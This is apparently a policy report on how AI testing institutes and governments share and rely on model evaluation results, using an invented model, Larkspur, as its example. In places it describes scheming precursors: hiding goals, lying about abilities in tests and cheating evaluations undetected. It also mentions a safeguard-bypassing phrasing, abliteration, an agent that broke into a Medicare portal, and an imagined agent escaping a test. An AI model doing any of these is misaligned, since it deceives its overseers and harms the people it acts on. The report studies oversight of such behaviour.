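Pistillo and Stix of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, propose that developers and institutes share some results much earlier. They divide a dangerous capability into precursors, the simpler skills that a model needs first. A burglar, for example, must be able to hold the tools and know how locks work before he can open a vault. They group the precursors into zones that lead towards a red line, the point at which the risk is unacceptable without adequate safeguards.

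Their example is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer doesn't share. In the first zones, the model can reason about itself and the people who oversee it. Later it can work out that it is more likely to succeed if it hides its goals. Closer to the red line, it can lie about its abilities in a test, and finally it can cheat its evaluations undetected.

A developer that found a precursor would tell an institute immediately, without waiting for release. The institute would then alert institutes abroad that could protect the information. Each zone would require stricter protection than the last, and the institute might classify results near the red line.

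| Item | Thurnherr | Pistillo and Stix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definition of an AI incident | Share | Not covered |
| An unreleased model can reason about who oversees it | Withhold from the network | Alert other institutes, with light protection |
| An unreleased model hides its abilities in a test | Withhold from the network, perhaps tell an ally | Alert institutes that can protect the information, perhaps as classified |
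| The same result after release | Case by case | Not covered, though the zone would be the same |
| The method that revealed the ability | Case by case | Could be left out of the alert |
| Model weights | Withhold | Not covered |

The largest disagreement is about unreleased models. Both papers treat the result as sensitive, but Thurnherr would share it with fewer recipients, while Pistillo and Stix would protect it more strongly. The two approaches could lead to the same decision about a single trusted ally, but they lead to opposite decisions in a large network with uneven security.

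The zones depend on models acquiring skills in the expected order and on testers catching the early ones. Either assumption may fail, and the first alert would then come from a late zone. Some of the early zones also no longer give any warning, since GPT-5.6 Sol already reasoned about its test environment. An institute would learn little from an alert that a new model can reason about oversight.

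Even so, the zones seem the better guide for warnings, because a capability's danger doesn't depend on when the company releases the model. Thurnherr's categories work better for tools, standards and methods, which the zones don't sort. An authority could use both by warning other authorities early that a model has reached a worrying capability, and deciding separately whether to send the method.

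### An exchange report on one page

To put this into practice, one authority would fill in a one-page exchange report on a model and send it to the others, which would then know what to ask the company. The form below is a proposed design, since neither paper contains one, and the model in it, Larkspur, is invented.

Suppose Larkspur is the Californian company's model, and Japan's institute has found the phrasing that gets past its safeguards. It writes to the AI Office and the Korean ministry:

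| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Sender and date | Japan's testing institute, 1 June 2026 |
| Model and version | Larkspur, release version saved on 14 March 2026; the company supplied the hash of the weights, and the institute hasn't checked it |
| File references | Master file, version 4, refusal claim; Japanese local file, version 2, language tests |
| Risk thresholds reached | Company's threshold for help with biological weapons: not tested. Guaranteed refusal rate of 98%: not met in Japanese |
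| Tests and conditions | 400 dangerous requests in Japanese, asked once each in plain wording and once in the new phrasing; filter on, default instructions, no tools; two Japanese readers marked every answer. Dangerous answers: 12 with plain wording, 92 with the new phrasing |
| Local safeguard differences | Approved biology laboratories in Japan have no filter: not tested. Korean partner's instructions: unknown |
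| Unresolved concerns | Does the phrasing work in other languages? The company says it will have a fix by 15 June. Until then, assume that the refusal claim fails for requests in Japanese |
| Handling limits | For named staff at the AI Office and the Korean ministry, who may use it to question the company and plan tests. Ask the institute before passing it on. The institute holds the wording of the attack and will show it under supervision |

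The page contains enough for a recipient to judge how serious the finding is. With the new phrasing, the model gave dangerous answers to 23% of the requests (95% Wilson interval about 19% to 27%). The guarantee allows 2%, and chance can't explain the difference. With plain wording the rate was 3% (interval about 2% to 5%), which alone would have been weak evidence against the guarantee.

The form needs separate entries for "not tested", "tested and not found", "unknown" and "withheld", because a reader might take a blank under biological weapons as good news. Entering "withheld" is awkward because it reveals that the sender has something to hide. A sender that can't reveal even that shouldn't send the form, since a false "not tested" would make every later report less believable.

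The recipient has to be able to comply with the handling limits. The AI Office can't promise not to share the page if its own law may require it to inform national authorities. It would have to tell the institute this first, and the institute could then shorten the page or accept that others may read it.

The recipient would use the page to decide what to investigate, as a tax authority uses a country-by-country report. The AI Office could ask the company for its Japanese test results under Article 91. The company's answer would go in the Office's file, so the Office wouldn't have to base a decision on a page whose evidence it had never seen.

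Even if the company has already sent its own correction, the exchange report is useful because the two may disagree. If the company called the weakness minor and the institute reported 92 dangerous answers, the AI Office would know what to investigate first.

### Trade secrets

Companies may object that every transfer makes it more likely that a competitor learns something valuable. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that the AI Act blurs the difference between publishing information and giving it to a regulator in confidence. Companies have legitimate worries that publication will help rivals copy a product, but a regulator has a legal duty to protect the information it receives. By that argument, a trade secret is a good reason not to publish a document but a much weaker reason to withhold it from an authority.

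The argument is somewhat less convincing abroad, where the duty of secrecy may be weaker or harder for the company to enforce. Sending a summary helps. Belfield suggests that a company could publicly state whether its data centre is secure enough to meet its commitments, and tell only trusted governments which security level it has reached and how. The Larkspur page is also a summary and contains no code, training data or weights.

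But a summary can omit important details. The company's "99% refused" left out the 40 requests that had returned an error. A recipient can't notice such an omission without the full record, so it should be able to ask for specific entries. Even a summarised exchange report about an unreleased model reveals that the model exists and may be close to launch. Belfield notes that companies may consider launch dates commercially sensitive.

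### Dangerous methods

Sharing test methods can be more dangerous than sharing trade secrets. Thurnherr points out that criminals could use the same special techniques that testers need to draw out a dangerous ability. Even a result without the method could show someone which line of attack is promising. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) warn in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that evaluations for chemical, biological and nuclear risks involve sensitive national security information that could leak to a partner.

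They also describe how, in the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. An authority may likewise be able to share a definition of an AI incident or a marking guide without revealing anything dangerous, but it can't do this with an attack on a safeguard, because the wording of the attack is the dangerous part.

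Supervised reading solves only part of the problem for an attack like that. A Korean official could read the wording in a secure room at the Japanese institute and judge whether its claim was credible, but couldn't find out whether the attack works on the Korean assistant.

The institute could instead run the attack on the Korean assistant and report only the score. The ministry would get its answer, but it would have to trust the institute's testing, and the Korean partner would have to give a foreign government access to its product. Either method takes time, so during a fast-moving incident the ministry might do better to switch off the affected feature based on the summary.

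### Losing voluntary access

The most serious objection is that sharing by institutes that can't compel a company to cooperate could leave every authority with less information than before. Thurnherr warns that companies may stop providing information if an institute mishandles it or shares it too widely. The institute may not even know what to ask for.

An authority can ask for the company's consent before each transfer. This protects their relationship, but it lets the company block unfavorable results. Suppose an institute tests ten models and finds serious weaknesses in three. If the companies allow it to share all seven good results but only one of the bad ones, authorities abroad will see serious weaknesses in one model out of eight and think the problem is less than half as common as it is.

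It would be better to get the company's consent in the access contract, before anyone knows the results. The contract could list the authorities that may receive an exchange report and give the company five working days to correct errors and mark trade secrets, but no power to block the report. If people were in immediate danger, the institute could send the report first and let the company respond afterwards. Some companies would refuse to sign, and an institute would have to decide whether broader sharing was worth losing access to a model. It might not be worth it for the only institute with access to a very capable model.

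The home government can also object, as the White House did to the UK institute's early access.

Companies have a further reason to worry about the AI Office, which takes part in the network of institutes and can also fine them. A company might let Japan's institute test its model but object to the results going to an office that could use them against it. Pistillo and Stix suggest a firewall that would let the AI Office's safety unit read a report while its enforcement staff saw only a version that didn't identify the company. They also suggest legal protection for companies that disclose a problem in good faith. The EU's cartel rules already give full immunity from fines to the first company that provides enough evidence for an investigation.

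A firewall between the AI Office's safety and enforcement staff would make companies more willing to share information. But the safety staff might then know for weeks that a model was dangerous while the enforcement staff, who could order the company to restrict it, knew nothing. Immunity from fines seems better, provided that the Office can still order corrective measures. Companies could then disclose a danger without fear of a fine, and the enforcement staff would still hear about it.

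## When one authority can rely on another's assessment

Japan's institute has told the AI Office and the Korean ministry that Larkspur gave dangerous answers to 23% of requests in the new phrasing. Neither authority has to accept this finding. An authority relies on another's assessment when it uses that assessment in reaching its own decision, and it can do so a little or a lot.

### Four degrees of reliance

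| Degree | What the authority does | What it has to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background | Reads the finding and asks the company about it | The sender is honest and has a reason for concern |
| Test data | Uses the 92 dangerous answers out of 400 in its own assessment | The testers were competent, recorded the results accurately and tested the version on sale at home |
| Conclusion | Adopts the other authority's judgement that a model is or isn't safe enough | The other authority is independent, reasons well and tolerates a similar amount of risk |
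| Compliance | Treats a company that obeys the other country's law as obeying its own | The other country's law is strict enough, and somebody enforces it |

An authority that uses another authority's finding only as background wastes a little correspondence if the finding is wrong, but one that accepts compliance abroad as compliance at home may never examine the model itself.

Reliance can go in one direction, so Kenya could use British test data even if the UK didn't use Kenya's. Under mutual recognition, each authority agrees to accept the other's assessments without repeating them. An authority can also rely on another for some claims and not others. For example, the Korean ministry could accept Japan's figures for requests in Japanese and still run its own tests in Korean.

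### Chemicals: shared data, separate decisions

The OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data system, based on a 1981 decision described in the OECD's *Chemical Safety and Biosafety Progress Report* (2021), requires governments to accept another country's non-clinical safety test data on chemicals if the laboratory followed two sets of shared rules. The Test Guidelines describe how to run each test, and the Principles of Good Laboratory Practice cover how a laboratory organises its studies and keeps its records.

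Each government inspects the laboratories in its own country and audits some of their studies at random. The OECD explains that the records have to be good enough for an inspector to trace a result long after the study ended.

If a laboratory in India tests a new pesticide under these rules, Canada has to accept the results, but only "for assessment purposes", in the OECD's words. Canadian officials can read the same data as their Indian colleagues and still keep the pesticide off the market.

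A country outside the OECD that joins the OECD's data-acceptance system has to accept the other participants' data before they have to accept its data. Three experts then visit the country to evaluate its inspection programme. According to the OECD, the country can become a full participant only if the OECD's working group agrees that the programme meets the requirements. The system now covers all 38 OECD members and seven other countries.

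The OECD's *Chemical safety and biosafety* gives the latest savings estimate, around €410 million a year. The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimated €309 million, and its calculation shows where such savings come from, though the newer estimate may rest on different assumptions.

For the 2019 estimate, the OECD surveyed governments and chemical companies in 2018. About two-thirds of the savings came from pesticides. Companies reported that testing a new pesticide cost about €21.5 million, and the OECD counted 11 new pesticides a year, each sold in an average of 3.5 regions. It assumed that without the system, every region after the first would reject 35% of the data and the company would have to repeat those tests:

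11 × €21.5 million × 2.5 further regions × 35% = €206.9 million

Other chemicals and shared paperwork brought the total to about €318 million. The OECD then subtracted €8.4 million for its own staff and the delegates who attend its meetings.

The 35% rejection rate is a guess about what would happen without the system, based partly on answers from companies that benefit from it. At a 20% rejection rate, the pesticide saving would fall to €118 million. The OECD considers 35% conservative because countries would be unlikely to accept 65% of data produced with unfamiliar methods. But the costs don't include the national laboratory inspections, which make the data trustworthy.

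### Medical devices: one audit, several uses

The Medical Device Single Audit Program checks manufacturers instead of test results. An auditing organisation recognised by the regulators audits a manufacturer once against the requirements of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. The FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)* lists the EU and the UK as observers, and Kenya and South Korea among the affiliate members. The participants ran a three-year pilot before deciding that the idea worked.

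Chemical regulators have to accept data that meet the rules, but medical device regulators choose how to use the audit report. According to *MDSAP*, a leaflet from BSI, which certifies manufacturers, Australia treats the report as part of the evidence for authorising a device, and Brazil treats it as an important input both before and after a device goes on sale.

The FDA relies on the report more heavily, since it may accept one in place of a routine inspection. But it still does its own inspections for radiation from electronic products. Quality Digest reported that during the pilot the FDA also kept "for cause" inspections, which follow a specific suspicion, and inspections before approval of the highest-risk devices. Giving up routine inspections but keeping those where a mistake would do the most harm seems a good rule for AI too.

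The closest AI equivalent is the annual audit in Illinois, which also checks a company's procedures and not its models.

### How much reliance AI can support

Authorities can already use foreign findings as background, and the exchange report on Larkspur is designed for this use. The next realistic step is for authorities to accept each other's test data.

Good laboratory practice would probably carry over to AI better than the test guidelines. A developer can train a model to do well on a published test, whereas publishing a skin irritation test doesn't change how a chemical behaves. Rules about recording the checkpoint, keeping logs and reporting excluded answers don't have this weakness. With those records, an inspector could pick an old test at random and trace its score back to the individual answers.

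The case for avoiding repeat tests is also weaker for AI than for chemicals. Repeating a chemical test uses animals as well as money, and the OECD estimated that its programme spares about 33,000 animals a year in tests of new industrial chemicals alone. Repeating an AI test mostly takes staff time and computing, and it may reveal an error in the first test.

In *Looking Ahead*, Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025) propose dividing work between the EU AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute. The UK institute might lead research into new evaluation methods, frontier capabilities and open-source testing software. The AI Office might focus on standardising evaluations, fitting them into regulation and supporting outside evaluators. The two would also agree on who evaluates which systems and recognise each other's results, perhaps starting with a memorandum of understanding. Tests that involve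 sensitive information would stay separate.

Dividing the research requires little trust because each side can check the other's methods, but dividing the models is riskier. If the AI Office left hacking tests to the UK and a company then withheld its model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, the AI Office would have no result for a model it had the legal power to test. It should keep enough staff and computing power to run the tests itself. The AI Office hadn't run any technical evaluations when Thurnherr and colleagues wrote, but it has since run models in the joint hacking tests.

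The UK could also accept foreign conclusions without a mutual agreement. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) recommends that a British law rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where possible, with a power to act directly in an emergency. The law would cover companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the UK. The UK still has no such law, so its institute does not have that emergency power.

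### Compliance abroad as compliance at home

California's SB 53 has a narrow equivalence clause that lets a company meet the state's incident-reporting standards by following federal ones. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A company that declares it will follow the designated federal standards then counts as complying with California's. If it breaks the federal standards, it also violates SB 53, so California can still penalise it.

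The clause covers only incident reporting and only federal rules, so a company that has reported an incident to the EU AI Office still has to report it to California if the incident qualifies there. California can also designate a federal rule that doesn't require reports to be sent to the state. Doing so could save companies some paperwork but leave the state knowing less about incidents than it does now.

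*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and co-authors, makes a much broader proposal, in which an international body would certify jurisdictions rather than companies. To qualify, a country would need rules and oversight that met an international minimum standard. Participating countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could stop exporting chips and other AI inputs to those jurisdictions.

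An international body that certified each country's system of AI oversight would not have to examine every model or hold every company's secrets. The chemicals system already does something similar on a small scale, with three experts evaluating a country's inspection programme rather than each laboratory. But certifying an entire system of AI oversight is a much bigger judgement, and a country with good laws can still approve a dangerous model.

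Few countries may be ready for their authorities to rely on each other's assessments. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that most were relatively well prepared institutionally but weaker in evaluation, verification and accountability. A certifier that looked mainly at laws and agencies could easily miss those weaknesses.

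### The same evidence and different limits

Suppose two authorities accept the company's English refusal test. The model failed to refuse 1% of the dangerous requests, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.6% to 1.5%. The authority that allows a failure rate of up to 2% can approve the model, but the one that allows only 1% can't be confident that the true rate is within its limit.

Two authorities can read the same evidence correctly and still set different limits. A larger test would make the estimate more precise, but it couldn't settle which limit is right, because that depends on how much a society values the model's benefits and how much harm it will accept to get them. American and European regulators disagreed in this way about lecanemab, an Alzheimer's drug.

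The words "safe enough" combine an estimate of the risk with a judgement that the risk is acceptable. An authority that wants others to use its work should report the two separately, so that a foreign authority can accept the estimate and apply its own limit. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest a similar approach for the EU and the UK, in which they would align how they measure risks but could set thresholds to suit domestic priorities.

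An authority can sometimes go further and adopt a stricter authority's conclusion. If a model has met the 1% limit, a country with a 2% limit has little reason to repeat the work, as long as the test conditions match its own market. Meeting the 2% limit, however, doesn't show that a model meets the 1% limit. Few authorities are stricter about everything. For example, a Californian conclusion that a model is safe enough wouldn't cover manipulation, which only the EU's list of risks includes.

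Separate limits work well when each country bears the consequences of its own choice. If a government tolerates more fraud in its country's language, its own residents will suffer most of it. But if it allows a model that helps people build a biological weapon, countries that refused the model are exposed too. For risks like that, the right to reject a foreign conclusion gives a country little protection, so governments need a common minimum standard.

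The best argument for the scheme by Trager and co-authors is that the threat of losing trade would give a permissive country a reason to raise its standards. But governments would first have to agree on minimum standards, and sharing test data is attractive partly because it lets them postpone that debate. They should probably start with the data anyway, since they can't enforce a common limit until they can measure whether a model has crossed it.

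### Unaccredited testers

An authority can't easily tell whether a foreign tester is competent. Accreditation would help, but AI has no established equivalent of the inspections that check whether labs follow good laboratory practice. Even companies don't know which firms to hire to check their compliance, according to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025).

Authorities could borrow the chemicals system's practice of a visit by three experts. They could also give a candidate institute a model with several weaknesses they already know about and see how many it finds. An institute that did well would earn acceptance for that kind of test only, because skill at getting around an English-language filter doesn't show that it can judge whether a model helps with laboratory work.

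Accreditation would have to expire, perhaps every year, because a team that could draw out the full ability of last year's models may not manage it with this year's. Small institutes might struggle to keep up, but they could seek accreditation only for testing in their own languages.

### Governments that favour their own companies

The developer's home government often gets the earliest access to a model, but it also gains the most if the model sells well abroad. Its institute might test honestly and still face pressure to describe a weakness as minor. A body that certified jurisdictions would have the same problem on a larger scale, because it would have to be willing to refuse to certify the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

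Authorities can protect themselves by relying on the home government's test data rather than its conclusions, because 2,000 individual answers are harder to slant than an overall judgment of "acceptable". Spot checks would make slanting the data harder still. The AI Office could repeat a random tenth of the requests on the same checkpoint and compare the scores, without telling the company or the first tester in advance which requests it would choose. Japan's institute couldn't do this if the company refused access, so an agreement to accept data should include access for spot checks.

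A government could use its right to refuse foreign assessments to reject good ones and protect a domestic company. An authority that refuses an assessment should therefore have to state in writing which claim it doubts and what evidence would change its mind. This requirement won't stop a determined government from doing so, but it will let other governments see whether that government demands the same evidence from its own companies.

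### When one mistaken review spreads

Suppose one of ten institutes tests a model and has a 20% chance of missing a serious weakness. If the other nine accept its result, there is a 20% chance that nobody finds the weakness.

Repeating every test ten times would waste a lot of scarce expertise. Each of the nine authorities could instead retest a random tenth of all models. That would add about one test per model on average and cut the chance that everyone misses the weakness to about 9%. If the nine coordinated so that exactly one of them repeated each test, the chance would fall to 4% (20% × 20%) with almost the same number of tests.

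These figures assume that the institutes make mistakes independently, which is too optimistic if they use the same task set or AI judge. The second institute should change the method as well as repeat the test. Thurnherr and colleagues similarly suggest that the EU and the UK each interpret results separately where the method is uncertain.

An authority should also record which foreign assessments each of its decisions depends on. If Japan's institute later discovers a fault in its Larkspur test, the Korean ministry can find the decisions it has to reopen. The ministry should be able to suspend its reliance on the test the same day and run its own test for cause, without waiting for the institutes to agree on who made the mistake.

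## The bodies through which governments share information

Japan's institute needs a way to send its exchange report on Larkspur to other authorities and some idea of what they will do with it. Governments could share such a report through several existing arrangements, but none appears to give one government a legal right to another's evidence.

| Arrangement | Who belongs | What passes through it | Who runs it | Does it bind? | What it has produced |
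| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International network of testing institutes | Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US | Test methods and the results of joint tests | The UK institute coordinates | No | Three joint exercises and one guidance document |
| The UK's bilateral agreements | The UK with the US, Canada and Australia | Expertise, test results and, with Canada, sensitive reports | The governments and their institutes | No | Tests with the US before release |
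| Hiroshima reporting framework | Any developer that volunteers | Public answers to a questionnaire | The OECD | No | 20 reports in the first round |
| Paris Call | At least six governments and nine companies | Planned: non-sensitive test results and incident warnings | Nobody yet | No | A declaration |
| US–China channel | The US and China | Notices of AI incidents | The two governments | Unclear | Unknown |

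### The network of testing institutes

The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, abbreviated NAAIMES in official documents.

Some members have also dropped "safety" from their names. The UK's institute replaced it with "security" in 2025. The American centre has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

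The network's new name describes a narrower job. Its members can agree on how to measure a model's hacking ability without agreeing on whether the model is too dangerous to release. That probably makes it easier for a US government that dislikes AI regulation to remain a member, but it also means the network is unlikely to declare a model unsafe.

The network met in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine learning conference. According to the AI Security Institute, companies and civil society groups attended, and members showed each other testing tools and discussed the difficulties of evaluating AI agents. Japan's institute could present its method for finding Japanese-language weaknesses at a meeting like this, but it couldn't safely share the wording of the attack.

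### The UK's agreements with the US, Canada and Australia

The UK and the US signed a memorandum of understanding in April 2024, under which their AI safety institutes planned to share information about models' abilities and risks, exchange staff and run at least one joint test. Their work that year on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 is still some of the best evidence that two governments can examine an unreleased model together.

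The memorandum didn't stop the White House from blocking the UK institute's early access in September 2026. The US government lifted that block on 11 October, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. An agreement between testing institutes gives little protection when a more senior part of one government decides to block access.

Canada and the UK announced a similar partnership in 2024. The Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* describes an intention to deepen cooperation between their institutes but creates no duty to send anything. The two governments renewed the partnership in October 2026 and added Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports. The Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, which have shared intelligence for decades and already have secure networks and staff with security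 clearances.

Those channels protect an attack's wording, but only among these five countries. In the Larkspur example, Japan's institute found the weakness, and the EU and South Korea need to know about it. None of the three belongs to the Five Eyes. A British official who learned of the weakness could send the details securely to Ottawa but would need a separate arrangement to send them to Seoul.

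The UK also has an agreement with Australia, but it could have helped with the Medicare breach only if the UK had known about the breach first. Governments can't share a warning that the company hasn't yet given to either of them.

The number of bilateral agreements also grows quickly with membership. Linking every pair of the network's ten members would take 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 agreements, and linking 20 members would take 190. Tax authorities manage thousands of such links because they all exchange the same report under the same rules, whereas AI institutes would first have to agree on a common report.

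### The Hiroshima reports

In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD has run a reporting framework for the code since February 2025. Participating developers answer a questionnaire on topics such as how they identify risks, secure their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers.

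The first round, in April 2025, produced 20 reports. Frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took part, as did Japanese telecoms companies whose models are far less capable. All answered the same questions, mostly in free text. If one company writes that it tests its models "regularly" and another writes "before major releases", a reader can't tell which tests more. The companies also describe their general practices, so nobody could use the reports to check a claim about a specific checkpoint.

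The framework is still useful for finding out who does what. A Kenyan official could read how 20 organisations say they handle incidents, and would not have to ask any of them for access. If a company later acted differently, the official could hold it to its answer.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, French president Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of about 50 people in Paris and by video. It followed talks between governments and AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian in June, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. The Élysée's official text of the meeting's closing declaration is the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

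The declaration has three parts. In the first, governments, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, focusing particularly on hacking, weapons and loss of control. They want to build on existing bodies, such as the network of testing institutes, which they say could make results easier to compare.

In the second part, on responsibility, developers promise to disclose what their models can do and the risks they know of. They also promise to support outside evaluation, but only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", in the version published by Government.nl. A company that allows little outside testing today could continue to do so without breaking the promise.

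Developers make a firmer promise on shutdowns, committing to mechanisms for stopping a model's operations within their control, including during training and internal use. These would cover an internal agent like the one that broke into the Medicare portal, but can't cover copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. The developers acknowledge a related danger, abliteration, in which someone edits a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests, but they don't commit to any particular response.

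Governments promise to clarify who is liable when a model causes large-scale damage, including across borders, and to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers. The third part, on warnings, has the weakest commitments, but it covers signs that serious harm may be coming, so a near miss would count as well as an attack.

### Which governments signed

Official copies of the declaration list different signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch copy, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK. Global News, a Canadian broadcaster, also counts Japan as an endorser.

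Japan almost certainly didn't sign. Its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, joined the meeting by video, but the government wasn't party to the resulting document, according to ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026) and Sada El-Balad's *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي لمواجهة التحديات الأمنية للذكاء الاصطناعي*. Minoru Kihara, the chief cabinet secretary, explained on 10 November that Japan shouldn't commit to a particular approach yet.

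It is less clear whether Britain and Sierra Leone signed, so six is the safer count. Both governments may have joined overnight, since the declaration was still open to new endorsements. But the nine names on the Dutch list are exactly those of France and the eight countries whose leaders took part, according to the French communiqué that ABC Color summarises, so somebody may have copied the attendance list. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, took part and offered the expertise of the UK's institute, but it doesn't mention a signature.

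The lists of companies also differ. Canada lists ten, including the Japanese developer Sakana AI, which is missing from the Dutch list. Canada also names four civil society signatories, including Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero. The French and Dutch copies call for urgent results on "verification", a word the Canadian copy omits. A version number and a list of changes would have prevented most of this confusion.

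### A public repository without a host

The declaration's most concrete promise is the public repository of evaluation findings. It could hold test results, risk assessments, benchmarking tools and protocols for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

Signatories still have to decide who will run the repository, what the format will be and who will judge whether a finding is sensitive. The last decision could determine what the public sees. Suppose the Californian company signed the declaration. It could publish the 99% refusal rate from its English test and withhold everything about the Japanese weakness as sensitive. Readers would then see only the refusal rate, because Japan's government didn't sign and has no commitment to publish its institute's finding of dangerous answers to 23% of requests.

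An independent host could reduce this problem by requiring an entry for every test on a common list, even if the entry says only "withheld". Readers would then at least know that a Japanese test existed. The network could draw up the list, although at most four of its ten members signed the declaration.

CAISSI's work with Scale AI, an American company that builds AI tests, illustrates a different difficulty with including benchmarking tools. Their DualChem benchmark has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and Scale ran it on roughly 30 frontier models. According to FedScoop, the models were about 50% accurate overall, and the best reached about 67%. The models usually answered even when they identified a question as having a possible harmful use.

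Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company keeps the questions private so that models can't learn them. Putting a benchmark like this in the repository would defeat that purpose. The repository could include the scores, the number of questions and a few retired examples, but it should leave out the live questions, even if none is dangerous by itself.

Critics doubt that the signatories will follow through. Stanciuc points out that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and Libnanews reports that the French communiqué includes no timetable or penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the content but that it would never work without regulators to follow up, because voluntary promises had failed before.

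He is probably right about the promises to manage risk, which outsiders can't easily check. The repository may fare better, because anyone can see whether a company has published its results. The signatories should start with a fixed format and a deadline for the first entries. Without them, a company that has published nothing can always claim to be preparing.

Governments could return to the matter at two later events. Takaichi wants Japan to host an AI summit soon, and Burnham plans to make AI a priority when the UK leads the G20 in 2027.

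### Washington and Beijing

After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the US announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China. Axios reported that American officials call the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Chinese government's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November, but it is unclear whether it took place.

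The channel serves a different purpose from an exchange report. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate attack. The US could use the channel to tell them quickly that the agent had escaped and what it was doing in response, without sending a model report or revealing how the model works.

The US and the Soviet Union used this idea in a 1971 agreement, in which they promised to notify each other immediately of an accident that could lead to a nuclear explosion. This required little trust, because each government had its own reasons to avoid a war by mistake.

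But a channel works only if somebody answers. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI incident would add a further problem, because the US government may not know it has anything to report to China until an American company tells it. OpenAI took weeks to find the Medicare breach and then tell anyone outside the company.

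### Proposals for a standing body

Several proposals would go beyond promises and create a permanent institution. Twenty countries backed the idea in a statement at the UN in September 2026. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, has proposed a "technology stability" board.

The name of Carney's board resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries created in 2009 after the financial crisis and which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. The Financial Stability Board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators. It recommends standards and reviews whether members follow them, but it can't order a country to do anything. A similar board for AI could agree on the fields of an exchange report and check each year which countries use them, without needing to hold any company's secrets.

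Around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for a body with a more demanding role in an open letter in October. CNA reports that the body would set containment standards for AI systems with strong hacking abilities and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which should eventually become public. The scientists also want developers to air-gap new frontier models at first, keeping them off outside networks.

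Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign. He argues that the recent incidents were mostly engineering failures, not signs of an existential danger. The registry could be useful whichever side is right about the long-term risk. Aviation authorities collect reports of engineering failures so that other companies can avoid repeating them, and Anthropic could likewise learn from an OpenAI test that leaked onto the internet.

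In 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. Its stated priorities include helping poorer countries benefit from AI, which attracts governments that worry more about being left behind than about rogue agents. The organization and a rival institution could each collect incident reports and share them only with their own members.

### How bank supervisors share files

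A board sets standards for everyone, but the Korean ministry's problem concerns one model from one company. Bank supervisors deal with this kind of problem through supervisory colleges. A college is a standing group of the authorities that oversee a single international bank, and it works roughly like this:

1. The authority in the bank's home country, which supervises the whole group, invites the authorities of the countries where the bank operates.
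2. They sign agreements on confidentiality and on what each will share.
3. The home authority sends its assessment of the group. The others report what they have seen locally.
4. They meet regularly, discuss the main risks and plan joint inspections.
5. Each authority then makes its own decisions under its own law.

Large colleges usually have two tiers. A core group covers the countries that matter most to the bank and sees detailed material, while a wider group gets a more general account.

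The tiers can leave out the countries with the most to lose. Suppose a subsidiary holds 1% of a bank's assets but 40% of the deposits in a small country. The home authority may consider the subsidiary unimportant, although its failure would wreck that country's economy. Kenya could be in the same position if half its hospitals used an AI model whose developer earned almost nothing there.

A college can combine what its supervisors know, but it can still fail if nobody can see the whole company. In the late 1980s, supervisors formed a college for the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, which had its main companies in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands and did much of its business from London. No authority oversaw the whole group, and the bank hid enormous frauds until supervisors closed it in July 1991.

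That is a serious obstacle for AI. An American authority would naturally chair a college on the Californian company, but CAISI sees only what the company agrees to show it, and California receives summaries that it mostly can't send abroad. The EU AI Office has the model report and can demand more. In banking, the home authority normally has the best information, but here the EU AI Office has it, and the US government may not want that office in charge.

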